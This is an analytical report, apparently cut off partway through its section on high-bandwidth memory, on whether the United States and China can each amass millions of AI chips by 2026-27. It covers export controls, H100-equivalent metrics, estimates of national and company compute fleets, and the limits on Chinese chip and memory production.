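# Whether the US and China can both secure millions of AI chips by 2026 to 2027, and what a gap between them would mean

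## What does the question ask, and what counts as millions of chips?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors specialised for the vast amounts of simple arithmetic these systems need. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China because it believes a country's chips affect what AI its companies and armed forces can have.

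In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models on some tasks at a lower cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and a debate began over whether US restrictions on chip exports to China had failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the restrictions mattered more than before. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips but was unsure whether China would get them too. Testing that prediction requires first deciding what to count, because "millions of chips" can mean amounts of computing power that differ more than tenfold.

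### What an AI chip is

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, the package contains a logic die that does the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and feed it to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires. The logic die and the HBM rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, that connects them.

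A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a more powerful chip put several dies in one package. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, has one logic die and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, also counts as one chip but has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

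Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks is called inference. Training usually depends on how much arithmetic the chips can do, while much of inference depends on how fast the memory can deliver data, because the chip must reread the model's numbers repeatedly as it generates an answer.

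### Why the United States controls chip exports

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The rules of October 2022 therefore required a licence to sell high-end AI chips to China. They also covered the machines that make advanced chips, so that Chinese factories could not supply what American firms no longer sold.

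The chip rule limited two properties, processing power and the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia then developed the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that complied with the limits, according to written testimony to Congress by the policy analyst Gregory Allen. The H800 had slower connections, but Amodei said in an interview published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that developers had found ways to work around this when training models.

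A year later, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the bureau announced that it would stop using connection speed as a criterion, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also limited performance density, the processing power per square millimetre of die, to stop buyers from assembling the same power from a larger number of small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less arithmetic power than the H100 but was still good at inference.

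The 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also set the official measure of chip performance, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. AI chips can work on numbers of 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits; shorter numbers allow more operations per second but bring more rounding error. A data-centre chip needs a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit ones. Denser chips need one at a lower TPP. The regulations displayed on CustomsMobile in August 2026 still required licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item.

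### Amodei's argument

Amodei's case runs in five steps.

1. Spending on training keeps rising even though each level of ability gets cheaper. More training gives steadily better results. In his illustration a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware lower the price of any given level, by a factor that he guessed at about four a year. Companies spend the savings on a more capable model, because the more capable model is worth so much more.
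2. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
3. It is most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In the ChinaTalk interview he put the critical period at 2026, 2027 "or at the latest, 2030".
4. Several American companies will have the chips by then.
5. Well-enforced export controls are the only thing that can prevent China from getting them as well. Here he relied on two further judgements. Chips from Huawei, China's leading designer, would not compete with American ones any time soon. And smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but hardly a million, since a trade worth $1 billion is much easier to hide than one worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

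If China gets the chips, both countries will have such AI, which Amodei called a bipolar world. Otherwise, the world will be unipolar, at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having it.

The first step has the most support. Amodei used it to explain DeepSeek's low costs. He reasoned that a year of ordinary progress would make a model three to four times cheaper to train, and that V3 was weaker than the American models by an amount worth perhaps a factor of two in training cost, so it should cost roughly eight times less. The second step has much less support, because Amodei didn't calculate how many chips a given level of ability would require. He also didn't say whether the millions of chips were for a single training run, for the many experiments around it, or for running many copies of the model afterwards.

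The two steps are also in tension. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year, a system that costs $40 billion to build in 2026 would cost about $10 billion in 2027. A country would then need millions of chips to build the system first, but one with fewer chips might still build it later. Amodei allowed for this when he said the unipolar world might be temporary.

He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. He has not softened his position. When the Trump administration moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia, whose sales are at stake, argues that withholding chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei.

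### Whose chips, and over what period

Amodei wrote that "multiple companies" in the United States would have the millions of chips, and then asked whether "China" would. Having millions of chips is a much harder test for a company than for a country, because a country can own several million chips while no single developer in it can use one million.

His prices fit the company reading. He valued DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, "tens of billions of dollars" buys between one million and about five million chips, so the whole sum would be one developer's budget.

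A developer's fleet is hard to count, however, because most of the leading developers rent their chips. Epoch AI explains in the notes to its chip ownership data that it counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. For China, the same data covers purchases by companies based there, includes a separate estimate of smuggled chips, and omits chips rented abroad. Chips also take weeks or months after delivery to start running in a data centre.

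The unit is also ambiguous. A count of chips can mean the number of physical packages or a total that converts different chips into a common measure. Epoch uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e. The world total had passed 15 million H100e in the figures Epoch released in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

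The table takes two million as the smallest number that "millions" can mean.

| Reading | What passes the test | What the reading is good for |
|---|---|---|
| National stock, in units | The country's companies own 2 million AI chips of any model | Easy to pass; treats weak and strong chips alike |
| National stock, in H100e | Their chips together match 2 million H100s | Shows total capacity, spread over many firms and uses |
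| One year's additions, in H100e | They gain 2 million H100e in a single year | Shows whether a gap is growing or closing |
| One developer's fleet, in H100e | A single developer has the use of 2 million H100e | Closest to Amodei's words about American companies |

### Converting one chip into another

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule requires a licence. A separate American rule, issued in January 2025, capped many countries' imports at a total of 790 million TPP. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated that with roughly 50,000 H100s, which also works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

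The same arithmetic works for the other relevant chips. Their speeds come from the Institute for Progress and Epoch, except for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its speed is calculated from the 16-bit speed of about 750 trillion operations a second that Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | One million chips, in H100e |
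|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 150,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | about 1,000 | 510,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 760,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 to 5,000 | 2.3 to 2.5 million |

It takes 66,000 B300s to do as much arithmetic as a million H20s, so national comparisons depend heavily on whether they count chips or computing power. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, a ratio of about one to four. In H100 equivalents (H100e), it expects 880,000 from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia, a ratio of about one to 26.

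The problem also affects Amodei's own evidence. In some interviews he had said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He corrected this in a footnote to a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, and added that it did not change the situation much. The difference could matter a good deal for training, where every 10,000 H20s are worth about 1,500 H100s.

Epoch converts chips to H100s by 8-bit speed in its ownership data but by TPP in its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, and the two methods give different results for the newest chips. A B300 can also work on 4-bit numbers, at 13,500 trillion operations a second or more, so its TPP is at least 54,000, equivalent to at least 3.4 H100s. The Institute for Progress considers such comparisons across chip generations misleading, because in late 2025 developers still did most of their training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. With no exports and no smuggling, the institute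 estimated the American advantage in compute made in 2026 at 21 times on the 8-bit measure and 49 times on the 4-bit one.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e compares chips by their rated peak arithmetic speed. Comparing them by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and the logic die, can give a quite different ranking. The H100 moves about 3.3 terabytes a second, and the 950DT, the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 that uses HBM, moves 4. By bandwidth, a million 950DTs equal about 1.2 million H100s, more than twice their H100e figure. The 950PR has the same logic but cheaper memory. It moves only 1.6 terabytes a second and is equivalent to about half an H100 on either measure.

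Chip counts also leave out networking. A large training run is spread over tens of thousands of chips, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data from another. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips at full speed in one rack. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, and it planned a system of 8,192 for the end of 2026. But distant chips in the larger system must share parts of the network, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows them down.

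Measured results confirm that the ratio of two chips' rated speeds can understate or overstate the difference in their output. The B300's rated 8-bit speed is about 2.3 to 2.5 times that of the H100 or the H200, which have the same arithmetic speed. On DeepSeek's R1 model, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100* recorded 8 to 14 times as much output from a B300 as from an H100, depending on how fast each user received an answer. On a different model, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — B300 vs H200* recorded only 77% to 93% more output from a B300 than from an H200, which has better memory than the H100.

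Software widens the gap between the specifications of Huawei's chips and the performance its customers get. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is more than a decade younger than Nvidia's CUDA, which dates from 2007, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. By specification, the 910C has 76% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, which Blablová and Rahman cite. When DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch they still could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. H100e figures therefore probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips in training, though they may understate that of its better chips in inference that depends on memory.

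## How much AI computing power does each country have now?

At the end of 2025, five American companies owned AI chips equal to about 14 million H100s. Chinese companies had access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), more than a third of it from chips rented abroad. Both totals have grown a lot since. The Chinese figure is much less certain because smuggled and rented chips leave few public records.

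### What American companies own and use

The estimate for the US is based on chip sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips totalling about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million and Meta 2.3 million. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These five companies, known as hyperscalers, run the largest fleets of data centres. Not all the chips sold were running yet. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, the figure was about 12 million.

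A company that owns chips does not necessarily use them to develop AI models. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with uses such as ranking ads and videos. Outside analysts thought Meta split its chips about evenly between advanced AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. OpenAI owns almost no chips but may have had more available to it at the end of 2025 than Google DeepMind did.

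Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, has the newest estimates of what each developer uses for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
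| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported, because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its fleet can draw, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type of server draws. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gave 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate.

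Anthropic's figure is weaker because it depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, and OpenAI had a motive to make a rival look small. The figure has some independent support, since Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing as OpenAI in 2025, while its power in the memo was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

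On these figures, Amodei's prediction that several American companies would have millions of chips had not quite come true by the end of 2025. None of the central estimates reaches two million H100e, though the ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind extend past that. A Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, and Epoch assumes OpenAI has about three of Nvidia's older Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, so the company's 1.74 million H100e is only about 1.1 million physical chips.

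The prediction has almost certainly come true during 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing that year, triple the 2025 amount. According to some outside forecasts, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by December, which Epoch AI said was roughly four times their computing power a year earlier. That would be about 7 million H100e for OpenAI and nearly 5 million for Anthropic. Anthropic has also rented all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. Google's supply has grown just as quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

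### Power, memory and money

American companies still want more chips than they can get. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is the amount of capacity Anthropic and OpenAI have been buying. Manufacturing is one limit on supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply chain for advanced logic dies, memory and packaging, all of which a chip needs.

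The United States has about 56 GW of data-centre power capacity and China about 24 GW, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). These figures cover data centres of all kinds, so they are a poor guide to the number of AI chips. A new data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build in the United States and 12 to 18 months in China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 GW short of the power they need by 2028. If that is roughly right, some chips will sit unused until there is power for them.

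Money may be the hardest limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to fund further growth. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep growing fourfold each year after that, total spending would have to more than double annually, which would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

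### ChinaTalk's two estimates for China

No Chinese developer has published figures like OpenAI's. In April 2026, ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's total AI computing power in two independent ways. The first, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips from every source.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
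| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The row for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Company reports also support the figure for Chinese-made chips, which includes about 700,000 H100e from Huawei, but how well those chips perform is less certain. The other two rows come from simulations that combine many uncertain guesses, and one news story can change them a lot. After prosecutors described a plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips through the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

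The legal and Chinese-made rows also show that most of China's chips are weak. They include about 4.4 million physical chips, 1.5 million of them Nvidia H20s, but their combined computing power equals that of fewer than 1.4 million H100s. By a simple count, China therefore had millions of chips even without any it smuggled or rented.

ChinaTalk published the second estimate, by Nick Corvino, a day later under the same title. Corvino worked out in four steps how much computing power China's AI services and laboratories would need.

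1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e running all the time. Business customers are the largest group, at about 50,000. Some 300 million casual users who ask a few short questions a day need only about 1,000.
2. Chips that answer requests are busy perhaps 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some in reserve. China would then need about 431,000 H100e for inference.
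3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino scaled this up from the hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, adding half again in case DeepSeek had understated them. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% of capacity, that requires about 128,000 H100e and brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Many chips are in transit, awaiting installation or idle. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the whole national fleet is working at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million.

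The two totals agree almost exactly, but this is weaker support than it seems because the last step of the demand estimate divides by a guessed 20%, which multiplies the result by five. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The method also counts some idle time twice, since the second and third steps already allow for idle chips. The computing power in use at an average moment is about 237,000 H100e for inference and 34,000 for training, and dividing the sum by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. The demand estimate shows that a fleet of 1 to 6 million is plausible, but most of the evidence for 2.8 million comes from the count of chips.

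### What has changed in 2026

China's total has probably risen to between 4 and 6 million H100e. The Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million in October 2026, including about 1 million in rented chips, and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented chips at about 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of roughly 6 million. ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third in April, but the November figure comes from a new model, so the actual share may not have fallen that far. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, put the rented share at about 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

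Chinese industry figures are lower. The market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to reach 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, or about 2.6 billion trillion operations a second, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That equals 2.6 million H100s if the operations use 16-bit numbers or 1.3 million if they use 8-bit numbers, but the article does not specify which. Smuggled chips are unlikely to appear in an official industry survey, and chips abroad may not either, so the true total could still be 4 million or more.

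The American stock has grown as well. World computing capacity rose about 2.6-fold in a year, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's November data. At that rate, the world total would grow from 20 million H100e in late 2025 to a little over 50 million by the end of 2026. If American companies kept a share of about 70%, they would own some 35 million, or six to nine times what Chinese companies own, rent and smuggle combined. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute higher, at about 16 times.

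### Why Epoch's shares for China are lower

ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e for China was about 14% of the world total at the end of 2025. According to Epoch's data, Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

These numbers differ mainly because some count chips by owner, some by location and some by user. Take a chip in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle owns and rents to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would credit it to Oracle, an American company. Epoch also uses customs records to work out where chips went, and its import data would place the chip in Malaysia. ChinaTalk would count it as Chinese because a Chinese company uses it.

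The ownership data also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It considers this roughly a third of China's total, which would put the total inside China at about 2 million H100e, excluding rented chips. That is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million on the same basis.

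Who can build the most capable AI depends more on who uses the chips than on who owns them or where they are. The chips in Johor can train a Chinese model, whoever owns them. But ownership and location determine who can take the chips away, and a Chinese company can lose a rented chip much more easily than one in its own data centre.

### How concentrated is China's compute?

The best evidence on the size of individual Chinese sites comes from satellite images. In November 2026 Epoch published a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch's researchers measured the cooling equipment on the buildings to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips the company had installed.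 As a check, they used the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

By one estimate, China's Horinger site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together are equivalent to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, equivalent to more than a million H100s.

Horinger is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. But Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Horinger is likely to fall further behind. Other large Chinese sites are similar in size. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists about 123,000 H100e at a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's site at Wuhu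 may reach 151,000 by the end of 2027.

Official figures also suggest that China has spread its chips across many sites. The district around Horinger has 62 data-centre projects at various stages and about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). All of Inner Mongolia, one of China's main regions for data centres, had 363,000 petaflops in August. Even on the more generous assumption that these are 16-bit operations, the region had the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s, around a third of Colossus 2.

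Inference is easy to divide between separate sites because each request needs only a small group of chips, but training a large model across distant data centres is much harder. ChinaTalk therefore made a narrower estimate that counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It estimated that about 3.6 million H100e were suitable for training the most advanced models, and that a third of this capacity was rented.

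### The fleets of individual Chinese companies

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, and most of what is known about Chinese developers comes from leaks and reports of contracts.

ByteDance probably has the most AI computing power of any Chinese company. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are likely to be Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Its analysts believe that ByteDance provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites. That would give ByteDance several hundred thousand H100e abroad, on top of its chips in China. ByteDance and the internet company Tencent also each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s in China in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

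Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, designs its own chips. According to ChinaTalk, its chip division had sold about 470,000 by April, but together they had only as much computing power as 70,500 H100s. Tencent had arranged to lease 100,000 chips in South-East Asia from Oracle, but Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after American officials raised concerns.

DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips when it trained R1, made up of 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Together, these equaled about 24,500 H100e, or 1.4% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. DeepSeek may have added many chips since. It now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China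 AI Data Center* (2026). These would add about 82,000 H100e. But an earlier account of the same plan, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, gave no size for the order and said the site was expected to open only partially in late 2027 or early 2028.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents much of its computing capacity. The White House said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand. Moonshot has since discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. It wanted them to serve its users rather than to train models. A cluster of 8,000 is equivalent to about 20,000 H100s.

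### Could one Chinese lab assemble a million H100e?

Three American developers had passed a million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch's central estimates. To pass a million today, a Chinese laboratory would need more than a quarter of the computing power in China's large clusters, including the rented ones.

China could power and house a million H100e. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, they would need about 2.1 GW, less than a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. In August 2026, the energy company Envision opened the first part of a campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times. The difficulty would be getting enough chips, since a million H100e would take about 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs or 2 million Ascend 950s. Huawei will make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and it has many other customers. Several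 large clusters in China use smuggled Nvidia chips, but industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say these fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training.

Renting was the quickest way for Chinese companies to get more computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents released by the US House of Representatives in November 2026. Depending on how they divided the chips, one of the two might have come close to a million H100e on its own. The Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. Since 19 November, it has also required a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s.

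If the department enforces that rule, a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to reach a million H100e before 2028 unless Beijing directs a large part of the national supply to it. ByteDance is the most likely exception because it already has so much capacity in Johor. It could reach a million if it keeps its chips there and adds a large share of Huawei's 2027 output, but it also needs chips for TikTok's video recommendations and its chatbot, Doubao.

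## How many AI chips can China make for itself by 2027?

Huawei and its Chinese rivals will make roughly 2 million AI chips in 2026. Most are weak by American standards, so their combined computing power will match that of only about 1.1 million H100s, which is as much as Nvidia ships every two and a half weeks. Output in 2027 will probably be between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Growth is slow because Huawei has been using up a stock of foreign memory, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough to replace it.

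### Making the logic dies

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make the logic dies. The most advanced factories print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which cannot print lines closer together than about 80 nanometres in one pass. To get finer patterns, it prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving only the film. Each round of this process doubles the number of lines.

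The method can produce quite dense chips. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 108 million for TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). But N6 is several generations old, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips has about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. The extra rounds also raise SMIC's costs and create more chances to misalign the layers. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 138 million, with even less room for error.

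Yield, the share of dies that work, is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone processors. Defects land on a wafer at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that figure to larger dies on a standard 30-centimetre wafer.

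| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 18% | about 14 |
| Near the largest possible | 800 | 12% | about 8 |

Each Ascend in the table needs two logic dies, and one wafer provides enough for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. A 950 is worth about half an H100 and a 910C about three quarters, so a wafer of 950s adds up to about 13 H100e and a wafer of 910Cs to only about 5. This explains why the 950, Huawei's 2026 flagship, has less arithmetic power than the 910C it replaces. Huawei could use the larger die earlier because TSMC, whose yields are much better, had made many of them. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi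 and colleagues, 2025).

Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts after April 2027 will not become a finished chip that year.

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than enough from the end of 2025, when they put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that the Japanese newspaper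 Nikkei gave a much lower figure for all of China in early 2026, fewer than 20,000 wafers a month.

At the yields in the table, and if 80% of finished packages work, Huawei's 2026 output of Ascend 950s takes about 4,400 wafers a month. The 910Cs would take another 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies, and every 20 million phone processors would take about 5,000. With 20 million phone processors, Huawei alone would fill most of a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, but only about a quarter of 60,000.

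SMIC's published results do not show how many AI chips it can make. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), but that figure covers all its products, old and new. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, partly because of demand related to AI. However, the products SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun mentioned were power, speciality-memory and controller chips rather than accelerators (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Earlier in the year, Zhao said that some new machines would stand idle because SMIC could not get the equipment to go with them.

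A second supplier, Hua Hong, is starting up. SMIC is licensing its advanced processes to this smaller rival on the government's instructions, according to Ahmad and Wagner. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong will likely produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Because production takes so long, few of these wafers will become AI chips before the second half of 2027.

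### Why memory is the tighter limit

The stronger Ascends also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little of it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the world's HBM, and since December 2024 US controls have barred them from selling the advanced types to China. China's main hope for making more of its own is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers and phones).

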